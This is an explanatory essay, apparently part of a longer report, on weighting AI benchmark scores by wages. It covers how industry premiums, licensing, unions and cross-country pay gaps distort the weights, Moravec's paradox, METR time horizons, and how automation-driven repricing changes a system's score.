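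Across the 23 countries surveyed, Hanushek and colleagues found that the figure was between 12% and 15% in eight, including all the Nordic countries, and 28% in the United States. It was lower in countries with stronger unions, stricter employment protection and larger public sectors.

This is good evidence that wages are related to ability, but the effect is small compared with the pay gaps between occupations. General and operations managers earn 4.2 times as much as fast food and counter workers. Even at the American rate, numeracy would have to differ by more than five standard deviations to explain that, far more than anyone would expect between the average manager and the average counter worker. Numeracy alone could never explain the whole difference, because managers need other skills too. Still, a wage-weighted score counts one manager as 4.2 counter workers, and the evidence on tested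 skills falls far short of justifying that ratio. The study also measures differences between people, and work that is hard for people may be easy for machines.

Someone who wants to keep wage weights could drop the claim about ability and say that the Charter's definition is meant to track consequences. Wages are the right measure of some consequences. If machines took over all five sanitation jobs in the invented town, the residents would gain the time of five people. They would not gain $2.78 million, because they already have clean streets. If the five workers could earn as much elsewhere, $250,000 is a fair estimate of the value of their time. If they could not, $250,000 is the income they stand to lose. Danger pay belongs in this calculation because the town would no longer have to pay it.

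Wages are a worse measure of a system's value when machines would do more of a task than people do now. A system that could do medical research would probably be used to do far more of it, and the benefits to patients could be many times the wages of the researchers it matched. Wages also leave out unpaid work at home. A robot that did all the cooking, housework and household driving in the United States would take over unpaid work worth about $3.3 trillion a year, but a wage-weighted score would include only the wages of paid cooks, cleaners and drivers whose jobs the robot could also do.

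## How institutions and countries change the weights

Two people can do the same work equally well and earn different amounts, depending on their employer, the law and where they live. These differences can change the work's weight in a wage-weighted score without making the work easier or harder for a machine.

### Employers and industries

Economists follow people who change jobs to separate an employer's effect on pay from differences in the workers it hires. If workers who move from firm A to firm B gain 10% on average, and those who move the other way lose 10%, firm B seems to pay 10% more for the same person. *Firm Wage Effects* (Kline, 2024) reviews the studies that use this method. In the United States and Europe, the standard deviation of these employer effects is about 20 log points, which means an employer one standard deviation above the average pays roughly 22% more for the same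 worker. The spread is wider in the least developed countries. Extra pay for unpleasant conditions is unlikely to be the main reason for these differences, because recent research finds that high-paying firms tend to offer better conditions too.

These differences change the weights only if the mix of generous and stingy employers varies across occupations, and generous employers do cluster in certain industries. *Industry Wage Differentials* (Card, Rothstein and Yi, 2023) used the earnings records of about 112 million US workers to estimate how much more each industry pays than restaurants would pay the same person.

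| Sector | Share of workers | Pay for the same worker, compared with restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Mining, oil and gas | 0.7% | +86% |
| Utilities | 0.9% | +63% |
| Information | 2.6% | +48% |
| Manufacturing | 12.0% | +42% |
| Professional and technical services | 7.5% | +39% |
| Finance and insurance | 5.7% | +38% |
| Transport and warehousing | 4.0% | +27% |
| Health care and social assistance | 14.6% | +21% |
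| Education | 10.5% | +14% |
| Retail | 8.7% | +12% |

At the extremes, a coal mine pays about 2.4 times what a bar would pay the same worker, though unreported tips may exaggerate that gap. The highest premiums are in physical industries such as mining and utilities, but those two employ few people. The premium averages about 40% in the four sectors with the most office work (information, finance, professional services and company management) and 24% in the rest of the economy.

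### Licences, unions and minimum wages

A licensing law bars people from an occupation until they have the required training or pass an exam. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) studies occupations that some states license and others don't, such as opticians and electricians. It estimates that licensing an occupation raises hourly pay by 15% and weekly hours by 3%, but reduces employment by 29%. These are log changes, so they sum to a fall of about 11 log points, or 10%, in the occupation's wage bill. Licensing can therefore lower an occupation's weight even when it raises pay.

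The size of the employment effect is uncertain. When Kleiner and Soltas compared only similar occupations within a state, the estimated fall in employment shrank to 8% and was no longer statistically significant. On those figures the wage bill would rise by about 9%.

Their results also don't cover doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. *Analyzing the Effects of Occupational Licensing on Earnings Inequality* (Bae, Kleiner and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 such occupations and found that their workers earned about 8% more than unlicensed workers with similar education, union membership and demographics. Between 1983 and 2019, the gap grew by 12 log points for highly paid medical occupations, such as doctors and dentists, but hardly changed for lawyers and psychologists. Part of the 8% may compensate workers for the jobs' drawbacks rather than result from restricted entry.

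Unions also raise pay, but mostly for different people. Beauregard, Lemieux and colleagues followed Canadian workers who moved between union and non-union jobs, and estimate that unions raise their members' pay by about 9%. The gains are largest for low-skill workers, according to NBER's *Unpacking the Union Wage Premium* (2025), so unions narrow pay gaps and shift weight towards lower-paid work. *What Do (Thousands of) Unions Do?* estimates separate premiums for more than 4,800 Brazilian unions and finds that they vary, with a standard deviation of 6–7%. In the United States, unions can have only a limited effect on the national weights, because they represented 11.2% of wage and salary workers in 2025, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Workers’ resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025*.

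A minimum wage raises the weight of low-paid work unless too many jobs disappear. In the invented economy of 100 workers, if a new minimum wage raises care workers' pay from $30,000 to $36,000 and all 40 keep their jobs, the office system's wage-weighted score falls from 60% to 58%. If one in six care jobs disappears, total care wages and the score stay at their original levels.

*Comparing Real Wage Rates* (Ashenfelter, 2012) shows how wage floors affect pay for a single job. Ashenfelter collected the pay of McDonald's crew members in more than 60 countries. In rich countries with high minimum pay, such as Denmark, crew members earn more relative to manufacturing workers than they do elsewhere.

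### Employer power and discrimination

Employers that face little competition for workers can pay them less than they add to revenue. Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022), in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*, estimate that the average US manufacturing plant pays a worker 65 cents of each extra dollar the worker brings in.

This shortfall makes it hard to say what the correct wage would be. Card and colleagues compared the estimates with their own and found that the manufacturing industries with the largest shortfalls also pay the highest premiums. Workers there earn more than they would elsewhere but less than the value they add. Correcting the weights by removing the premium would make these industries count for less, while correcting them by raising pay to the worker's full contribution would make them count for more.

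Discrimination lowers an occupation's weight if it holds down the pay of the group that does most of the work. Some discrimination may come from employers' assumptions about workers they know little about. Bae and colleagues cite an estimate that a licence raises Black men's pay by 16%, more than it raises white men's, because employers can infer from it that the holder probably has no criminal record. They also find that women in licensed occupations earn about 13% more than similar women in unlicensed ones, while the gap for men is about 1%.

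Differences between countries are usually far larger. *The Place Premium* (Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett, 2008) concludes that barriers to migration typically cause larger pay gaps than discrimination against women or ethnic groups does within a single labour market.

### The same work in another country

Clemens and colleagues used pay records for more than two million workers in 43 countries. They compared people in the United States with people abroad who were born and educated in the same country, were of the same sex, had the same years of schooling and work experience, and also lived in a rural or urban area like them. A Nigerian man in the United States earned about eight times as much as a similar man in Nigeria, according to the Center for Global Development, which published the study.

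Migrants may be more able or ambitious than people who stay, in ways that schooling and experience don't capture. The comparison would then overstate how much the country matters. Clemens and colleagues tested for this and found that the overstatement can be significant but is typically modest. In a later version, Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett (2016) calculated a lower bound on the barriers to entering the United States, which for low-skill men are equivalent to a price of more than $13,700 per worker per year on average.

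Ashenfelter's McDonald's data hold the job constant instead of the person. The company's 600-page manual specifies how to prepare the food, with timetables and photographs. Crew members in Mumbai and Chicago therefore do nearly the same work with nearly the same equipment, but their pay in 2007 was very different.

| Country or region | Hourly pay | Price of a Big Mac | Big Macs per hour of work |
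|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | $9.44 | $4.23 | 2.23 |
| Japan | $7.37 | $2.39 | 3.09 |
| United States | $7.33 | $3.04 | 2.41 |
| Russia | $2.34 | $1.96 | 1.19 |
| Latin America | $1.06 | $3.05 | 0.35 |
| China | $0.81 | $1.42 | 0.57 |
| India | $0.46 | $1.29 | 0.35 |

American McDonald's crew members earned 16 times as much as Indian ones in dollars, and their pay could buy about seven times as many Big Macs. Ashenfelter attributes such gaps almost entirely to each economy's overall productivity, not to the workers' skill. Pay for this job also varies within the US, where *The U.S. Low-Wage Structure* (Ashenfelter and Jurajda, 2024) found large and growing differences between counties.

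### Why services cost less in poor countries

The gap is smaller in Big Macs than in dollars because a dollar buys more in India. Economists describe what pay will buy as its purchasing power. Goods that cross borders easily, such as shirts, cost roughly the same everywhere. Services such as haircuts don't cross borders, and their prices depend on local wages.

Suppose a factory worker makes ten shirts an hour in a rich country and one in a poor country, and each shirt adds $2 to the factory's revenue after materials. Factory pay will be about $20 an hour in the first country and $2 in the second. Barbers in both countries give two haircuts an hour. To keep them from leaving for the factory, a barbershop has to match factory pay, so a haircut costs about $10 in the rich country and $1 in the poor one. The rich country's barber earns ten times as much for the same number of haircuts. Economists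 call this the Balassa–Samuelson effect.

A shirt and a haircut together cost $12 in the rich country and $3 in the poor one. An hour's pay buys a barber 1.67 of these baskets in the rich country and 0.67 in the poor one, so the barber in the rich country earns 2.5 times as much in real terms, rather than 10 times.

This answer depends on what is in the basket, and two baskets can give opposite answers that are both correct. Ashenfelter gives an example from 1704, when wages in London were 3.67 times those in Canton. A basket based on English spending cost three times as much in London as in Canton, so London wages bought 22% more of it. A basket based on Chinese spending cost 4.91 times as much, so London wages bought 25% less of it.

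### What cancels and what doesn't

Most of these gaps have no effect on weights within one country. Weights are shares of the total wage bill, so they stay the same if every wage is eight times higher. Exchange rates and a single adjustment for purchasing power also leave them unchanged. In the shirt example, barbers and factory workers earn equal pay within each country, so an hour of barbering has the same weight there as an hour of factory work.

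Differences in relative pay do not cancel. A second invented country has the same jobs as the first but more equal pay.

| Group | Workers | Pay in first country | Share of wages | Pay in second country | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 40 | $30,000 | 20% | $45,000 | 32% |
| Drivers and cleaners | 30 | $40,000 | 20% | $50,000 | 27% |
| Office analysts | 20 | $90,000 | 30% | $70,000 | 25% |
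| Licensed professionals | 10 | $180,000 | 30% | $90,000 | 16% |

The system that does all the office work and nothing else covers 60% of wages in the first country and 41% in the second. If "most" means more than half of wages, it passes only in the first, although the system and the jobs are the same in both. Real countries differ in this way too. Hanushek and colleagues' figures imply that higher skill brings much less extra pay in the Nordic countries than in the United States.

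A different mix of jobs also changes the weights. If a third country has the same pay rates as the first but employs 50 care workers, 35 drivers and cleaners, 10 analysts and 5 professionals, the office system covers 38% of wages.

### Noise or bias

A distortion in pay matters only if it is related to what the system can do. To make this exact, let wᵢ be the weight of task i without the distortion, and pᵢ the system's success rate on it. Suppose the distortion multiplies the task's wage bill by 1 + eᵢ, so that eᵢ is 0.2 for a task whose wage bill is 20% too high.

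After this change the weights no longer sum to one. They sum to 1 + ē, where ē is the average distortion, Σwᵢeᵢ. Dividing by that total gives the distorted weights:

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i(1+e_i)}{1+\bar e}$$

The distorted score is the sum of these weights times the success rates:

$$S' = \sum_i w_i' p_i = \frac{S + \sum_i w_i e_i p_i}{1+\bar e}$$

Subtracting the original score S leaves

$$S' - S = \frac{\sum_i w_i e_i p_i - \bar e\, S}{1+\bar e} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e,p)}{1+\bar e}$$

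The last step uses the definition of covariance, which is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. All the averages use the undistorted weights, and S is the average of p. The covariance is positive if wage bills are most inflated where the machine succeeds most, and negative if they are most inflated where it fails.

If e is the same for every task, the covariance is zero, which is why a general difference in pay cancels. The covariance is also zero if p is the same for every task, so distorted wages affect only the scores of systems with uneven abilities. A system that succeeds on 60% of attempts at every task scores 0.6 in any country.

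If we take the first invented country's weights as undistorted, e in the second is +50% for care workers, +25% for drivers and cleaners, −22% for analysts and −50% for professionals. The average distortion is −0.067 and the covariance is −0.177. Dividing −0.177 by 0.933 gives −0.19, which is the fall from 60% to 41%. The choice of the first country's pay as the standard is arbitrary, and if we start from the second country instead, the same formula gives a rise of 19 points.

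Distortions unrelated to how well machines do the tasks raise the score about as often as they lower it, and they matter less as the list of tasks grows. If the wage bill for each of the four groups is wrong by a random 20% or so, the office system's score will typically be off by about five points. If there were 400 equally weighted tasks and a system could do 60% of them, random errors of the same size would typically move the score by only half a point.

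US industry premiums seem to create a bias towards office work, which a longer list does not remove. Suppose the analysts work in finance, the professionals in professional services, the care workers in health care, and the drivers and cleaners in transport and building services. Removing Card and colleagues' premiums from each group's pay then lowers the office system's score from 60% to 57%.

Licensing has a smaller effect in this example. If the professionals' pay includes the 8% premium that Bae and colleagues estimate, removing it lowers the score from 60% to 59%. Licensing can also bias the score against desk work, because a premium for nurses lowers the score of a system that can't lift a patient. Teachers and nurses make up about two-thirds of the workers in the 22 licensed occupations, and many of the others are electricians, barbers and dental hygienists.

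### Correcting the weights

One remedy is to use several countries' weights and either report the range of scores or combine the weights. Averaging the two invented countries' weights gives the office system a score of 50.5%, barely a majority. Averaging assumes that each country is an equally good guide, whatever its size, and that the countries' distortions differ enough to offset one another. If every country restricts entry to the legal profession, averaging will not remove the effect of those restrictions.

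Adding the countries' wage bills together gives larger economies more influence, but it also makes the score depend on each country's general level of pay. Suppose pay in the second country is a tenth of the amounts in the table, while prices are a fifth of those in the first. In dollars, the first country accounts for over 90% of the combined wage bill, and the office system scores 58%. Adjusting for purchasing power makes the second country's pay count for five times as much and lowers the score to 54%. This adjustment assumes that one basket of goods suits both countries, which was not true of London and Canton. It also does not correct the distortions within each country.

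The other remedy is to subtract estimated premiums from pay. Card and colleagues' method assumes that a worker's skill raises pay by the same proportion at every employer, and that people don't change jobs for reasons connected with other changes in their pay. Their tests reject the second assumption in its strict form, though they consider it a good approximation. (Their choice of restaurants as the baseline makes no difference, because a different baseline would change every wage by the same proportion.)

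Subtracting a pay premium also leaves the number of jobs uncorrected. By Kleiner and Soltas' main estimates, an occupation's wage bill would be about 11% higher without licensing, because the extra workers would more than make up for the lower pay. Removing the 15% pay premium while keeping today's employment would therefore lower the occupation's weight when it should rise.

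## Moravec's paradox: pay and machine difficulty

Even without any distortions in pay, wages would reflect what is hard to get people to do, which may differ from what is hard for machines. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Moravec's paradox is the general claim that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

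### Old skills and new ones

Moravec explained the paradox through evolution. In a passage quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that the brain's senses and motor control draw on a billion years of experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He calls deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". On this view, people catch a ball without effort because their brains are extremely good at it, but they struggle with algebra because they are bad at it, so a machine doesn't have to be very good at algebra to match them.

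Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks this explanation captures something important but needs refining. The human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, far too few to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so evolution must have worked mainly on how the brain learns, not on the details of each skill. Erdil also argues that evolution refines a skill heavily only if the skill is old and being better at it greatly helps an animal survive and reproduce, as with seeing and moving. Age alone is not enough, since animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do.

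Erdil also suggests that the pattern surprises people because we tend to judge how hard something is by how far the best people are ahead of everyone else. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, while metabolic efficiency never varies that much between people. When evolution has refined an ability for a long time, most people have nearly the same amount of it, so it looks easy.

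### Why common skills are cheap

Workers are cheap to hire for a job that almost everyone can do. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 950 can fold laundry and 30 can prepare a company's accounts. Local firms want to hire 40 people for each job. A laundry that pays slightly more than the shop next door can choose from hundreds of applicants. The firms that need accountants have to outbid one another, and pay rises until ten of the 40 posts are no longer worth filling.

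Accounting software works with numbers and written rules, while a laundry-folding robot has to find the corner of a crumpled shirt. The difficulty of building that robot does not affect what a laundry pays people to fold shirts.

Some physical work is well paid. Erdil expects surgeons, like plumbers and car mechanics, to be hard to automate because they need dexterity. Surgeons earn a lot because few people have their training, but a machine that replaced them would also need steady hands and good eyesight. The difficulty of automating a job depends on whichever ability is hardest to build, which may not be the rare ability that mostly determines the job's pay.

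Weighting work by pay therefore gives physical work less weight per worker, though the effect is moderate on average. By Dingel and Neiman's figures, jobs that people cannot do from home make up about 63% of US jobs and 54% of wages. On average, each gets about 69% of the weight of a job that people can do from home. Together they still get more than half the total weight because there are so many of them.

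### Are machines better at well-paid work?

Eloundou and colleagues found higher exposure in better-paid occupations, which fits Moravec's paradox. But tests of what models can actually do give a more complicated picture.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on examples of 6,648 O*NET tasks. They kept only tasks that involve text and for which GPT-4 predicted that a model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. Workers with relevant experience then rated the models' answers from 1 to 9. An answer succeeded if it scored at least 7, meaning that a manager would accept it without edits. Across models, 60% of answers succeeded.

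| Job family | Success rate | Average time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Health practitioners and technicians | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
| Food preparation and serving | 64.8% | 2.4 hours |
| Healthcare support | 68.0% | 1.3 hours |
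| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |

The six families with the lowest success rates, which also include science and business, are all well-paid professional fields. Models did better on text tasks from kitchens and repair shops. If the paradox applied to every kind of work, models should have done better on the professional tasks.

These results don't contradict Moravec, because the models weren't tested on physical tasks such as cooking a meal or repairing an engine. The 69% for repair work covers only tasks that a model can answer in writing. Raters may also have applied different standards, since a lawyer checking a contract for errors may be stricter than a mechanic reading a maintenance plan. Still, the table is evidence that models have more trouble with better-paid kinds of written work.

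METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compared pay with machine difficulty more directly in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It found no significant correlation between the prices of jobs in SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of freelance programming, and the success of OpenAI's o1 model on them. This surprised METR because models fail more often on harder tasks in other benchmarks that seem similar. The prices at least partly reflect how hard people found the jobs. The result covers only one older model and one company's software, so it is weak evidence about pay in general.

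GDPval's results are similar. GLM 5.2 scored the same with wage-bill weights as with equal weights, so by the covariance formula above, its success was almost unrelated to the size of an occupation's wage bill. (That depends on the number of workers as well as their pay.)

### Does longer work defeat machines?

A task's price also depends on how long it takes a person. That time might be a good guide to how difficult the task is for machines, even if wages are a poor one.

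METR's best-known measure relies on that idea. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve for each AI system:

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here p(t) is the system's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The parameter α is higher for more capable systems, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon, the task length at which p is one half, is 2^(α/β). At METR's average β of about 0.6, a system with a two-hour horizon would succeed on about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 14% of sixteen-hour tasks.

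The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI runs, and it describes average performance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

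Even in software, difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, letting difficulty rise at different rates for tasks of different lengths. They found that difficulty barely changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily with the logarithm of time. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

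The length of tasks that AI models can finish has grown quickly. GPT-4 could finish tasks that take a person about four minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

On the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, AI agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The Center for AI Safety found this in 2026 by grouping the index's freelance projects by how long professionals had taken to complete them. The model used to calculate time horizons therefore fits the index's data poorly, so the center decided not to calculate them.

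Both results can be right because the index mixes many kinds of work. For example, an agent could be much better at programming than at music, and programming projects might tend to be longer.

| | Short projects | Long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 80 projects, 10% succeed | 20 projects, 5% succeed |
| Programming | 20 projects, 40% succeed | 80 projects, 20% succeed |
| All | 100 projects, 16% succeed | 100 projects, 17% succeed |

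Within each kind of work, the agent succeeds half as often on long projects. The two kinds combined show no decline, because most of the long projects are of the kind the agent does better. The real index also has only 240 projects, and Claude Fable 5 succeeded on about 38 of them, so a few lucky results could hide a modest decline.

But mixing can't be the whole explanation, because Mertens and colleagues also found that success depended only weakly on task length, even within job families. Across all their tasks, a tenfold increase in length lowered the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points from 60%. They found no statistically significant decline in roughly half of the 22 families. The slope on METR's software tasks was four times as steep.

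Length seems to make a task harder for machines when it adds steps that depend on one another. Debugging a complex program is like the 20-step report described earlier, where one uncorrected error ruins the result. But METR points out that questions about an hour-long video often require no more reasoning than questions about a short one. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a small drop for such a large difference in length.

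Mertens and colleagues' test design may also have flattened the curve. The requests gave the models all the information they needed, and the instructions limited responses to 700 words. An engineer who spends 20 hours on a task may use most of that time finding information and checking drawings, which the models didn't have to do. Mertens and colleagues accept that errors in the reported times may hide some of the decline, but calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference from METR's result.

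A task's length is also a poor indicator of whether it needs judgement. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added longer and more open-ended work to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the models' results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively on programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but nobody has an automatic check for a good research idea.

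### The case against the paradox

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in AI as Normal Technology that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A fair test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for machines, and plot one against the other. The usual examples come from only two of the four corners of that plot. Soccer is easy for people and hard for machines, while searching the web is the reverse. Researchers rarely mention tic-tac-toe, which is easy for both, or predicting hit songs, which is hard for both. Leaving out these two kinds of task is bound to make it look as though tasks that are easier for people are harder for machines. Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes what AI researchers choose to work on.

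*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes a similar objection but still considers the observation useful. It lists protein folding among the problems that are hard for both people and computers, but AI systems now predict it well, so any such list can go out of date.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked in tiny worlds with complete rules, such as stacking blocks. They failed in open-ended settings, where reasoning depends on the same common sense that is supposed to be hard for machines. Perhaps there is no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could acquire without the older abilities it depends on. Success in a closed world can also be misleading. Epoch AI's essay *Where is my ten minute AGI?* notes that if METR had measured time horizons on chess, computers of the early 1990s would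 already have had horizons of hours or days.

Computer vision is the best counterexample. People cited it as proof of the paradox until deep learning suddenly improved object recognition around 2012. According to Narayanan, researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind that improvement before Moravec's book appeared, but lacked the right hardware. An engineer in 1988 could reasonably have thought computer vision was nearly impossible, but there was no biological reason for it to stay that way.

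Erdil accepts that comparisons with the brain are speculative but thinks they still help with forecasting. In 2024 he predicted that software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics would be automated relatively early, and that jobs demanding dexterity would take longer. AI's progress in both fields since then has supported the first half of that prediction. This is better evidence for the paradox than a list of old examples, though neither is a fair sample of tasks.

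A definition based on paid work can take its list of tasks from official statistics, but paid work is a biased sample of all tasks. Employers rarely pay people to add up columns of figures all day, because a computer does it for almost nothing. Once the tasks that are easy for both people and machines are automated, most of the work that people still do for pay and find easy is hard for machines. Moravec's pattern could therefore hold for paid work even if it fails for tasks in general.

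### Driverless cars and robots

Driving is a good test of the paradox because most adults can learn it and driving jobs pay modestly. Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and by 2026 driverless cars and trucks were in real use. Narayanan describes the cars as already much safer than human drivers. The years of development support Moravec's view that perception and movement are hard to build into machines, but the outcome shows that it is risky to assume machines will never do a task because it is hard for them.

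Progress in driving has also been slower than in programming. METR (2025) estimated that Tesla's self-driving system was doubling its performance about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for software, mathematics and science questions.

AI systems still do badly at most other physical work. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tests AI models in simulated workplaces. The best general-purpose models completed none of the 25 test tasks and earned an average of 0.06 out of 1 for partial progress. On an easier set of tasks, the best model scored 32%.

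Its benchmark, RoboWorld, uses economic value to choose physical work, much as GDPval does for office work. A language model splits the physical part of each occupation's tasks into small actions and weights each action by the value of its task. Tightening, for example, covers 529 actions, from driving screws to threading spark plugs. A selection program then chooses simulations that cover as much valuable work as possible, with extra rounds to include every major occupational group and everyday activities such as housework. Aggarwal and Welleck selected 120 simulations this way and have built 25, including ones for folding laundry, pouring wine and welding.

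In one task, a robot has to weld a bracket to a steel plate. The model receives camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and sends commands to move the arm and torch. A program checks the finished weld against a professional welding code. If the weld fails, the model gets credit for the part that is sound.

Aggarwal and Welleck deliberately created tasks that current models could not do, so the score of zero is not an estimate of how much physical work AI can perform. They also tested general-purpose models, and found that practice and training on demonstrations improved results substantially. However, the simulation is easier than real work such as welding in one respect, because it pauses while a model decides what to do.

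### What happens when benchmarks leave out physical work

Few benchmarks test physical work. Wang and colleagues examined 43 benchmarks, and the two that cover physical work contain only 0.7% of the tasks. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the tests by Mertens and colleagues leave physical work out. METR points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks it studied barely test the main skills of either.

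Leaving out physical work can hide the mismatch between pay and machine difficulty, or even reverse it. Suppose an AI system in the invented economy of 100 workers succeeds at 90% of the analysts' work, 70% of the professionals' work and none of the rest.

| Work included | Score weighted by jobs | Score weighted by wages |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 25% | 48% |
| Office work only | 83% | 80% |

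Across the whole economy, weighting by wages instead of jobs almost doubles the score, because the system fails at all the low-paid work. In a benchmark limited to office work, the same change lowers the score slightly, because the professionals earn more than the analysts and their work is harder for the system. Someone who saw only the office results might conclude that wage weights make little difference, or even that they make a high score harder to reach.

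The second row resembles what Mertens and colleagues found within written work, so we can't tell from it whether Moravec's paradox holds across the economy. To find out, researchers would need to test the same systems on written and physical tasks, choosing the physical tasks as a fair sample rather than for their difficulty.

### A fault in the weights, or in how people read them

Wage weights do not need to track how hard tasks are for machines. A weight should reflect how much a task matters, and the success rate already accounts for difficulty. If folding laundry is hard for a machine, its success rate on that task will be low. If the task also got extra weight for being hard, the score would measure how impressive a system's abilities are rather than how much paid work it can do.

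A wage-weighted score measures the share of wages paid for work a system can do, which can be a poor guide to how much difficulty remains. Suppose a system's score in the invented economy rises from 20% to 40% to 60% in successive years. Extending that line gives 100% two years later. But if the first 60% covers all the office work, the remaining 40% is caring, driving and cleaning. That work could be much harder for machines than the office work, and years of progress on spreadsheets may be almost no help in predicting how long automating it will take.

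The mismatch does matter for a definition that uses the word "general", because a system that cannot handle objects can pass a test based on a majority of wages. The fully specified definition prevents this by setting a minimum for every occupational group, which doesn't require estimating how hard each task is. Reporting physical and digital work separately would also show where a system fails.

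Weights based on machine difficulty would be much less stable than weights based on pay. Recognising objects in photographs would have had a large weight in 2010 and a small one a few years later. A system that was good at it would have lost much of its score, even though it could still do everything it did before.

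## What happens to the weights when automation changes prices

In the invented economy of 100 workers, the office system scores 60% because it can do the work of the analysts and professionals, who earn $3.6 million of the $6 million in total pay. They earned that money when only people could do office work. Once a machine can do it too, buyers have little reason to keep paying the old price. Repricing is a change in the pay for a task because machines can now do that task or others, and it changes the task's weight.

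### The same system at 60% and at 13%

Suppose competition from the office system cuts the price of all office work by 90%, whether people or machines do it, and buyers still want the same amount of each kind of work. Spending on office work falls from $3.6 million to $360,000. Spending on care, driving and cleaning stays at $2.4 million.

Fixed weights come from one base year. If that is the year before prices fell, the score doesn't change:

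$$S_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{3.6}{3.6 + 2.4} = 0.60$$

Current weights come from the present year, and they give a very different answer:

$$S_{\text{current}} = \frac{0.36}{0.36 + 2.4} \approx 0.13$$

The system is no worse than it was. Its score fell because it does office work so cheaply that office work no longer costs much. Prices don't have to fall by 90% to affect the verdict, since a fall of one third brings the score down to exactly 50%, which is no longer "most". (Weights based on wages alone would go further. If employers dismissed all 30 office workers, office work would have no weight at all.)

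Lower prices also attract buyers. If people buy three times as much office work at the new price, they spend $1.08 million on it. The system's share then depends on which year's prices and which year's amounts of work go into the calculation.

| | Old prices | New prices |
|---|---|---|
| Old amounts of work | 60% | 13% |
| New amounts of work | 82% | 31% |

If buyers wanted ten times as much office work, spending on it would return to $3.6 million and the current-weight score would return to 60%. If they wanted even more, the score would rise above 60%. This could happen. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) notes that lower costs may increase demand enough for employment in an industry to grow, even as AI makes each worker more productive.

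### Farming as the base year

Fixed weights avoid this problem, but they get out of date. Around 1800, roughly three-quarters of American workers were in farming, so weights fixed then would still give farming about three-quarters of the total. This example counts workers instead of wages because many farm workers were enslaved or worked unpaid on family farms.

According to the US Department of Agriculture, growing 100 bushels of wheat took 250 to 300 hours of labour in 1830. A century later, tractors and combine harvesters had cut that to 15 to 20 hours, a reduction of about 94%. If machines had cut the hours for all farm work by the same proportion, they would have scored about 70% by the weights of 1800, when farm work had a weight of 0.75 (0.75 × 0.94), before anyone had built an electronic computer. Cotton picking and milking took longer to mechanise, but machines now do most of that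 work too.

A combine harvester is not a general AI. It needs a driver and can only harvest, so it fails the Charter's requirement of high autonomy. The weights don't exclude it, because with an early enough base year, machines passed the "most economically valuable work" part of the definition long ago.

### Lessons from price indices

Statisticians who measure inflation face a similar choice. They compare what a basket of goods costs in two years, and have to decide which year's basket to use. In 1871 Étienne Laspeyres proposed using the earlier year's basket, and in 1874 Hermann Paasche proposed using the later year's. Irving Fisher later favoured the geometric mean of the two resulting indices, which is the square root of their product.

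$$L = \frac{\sum c_1 q_0}{\sum c_0 q_0}, \qquad P = \frac{\sum c_1 q_1}{\sum c_0 q_1}, \qquad F = \sqrt{L \times P}$$

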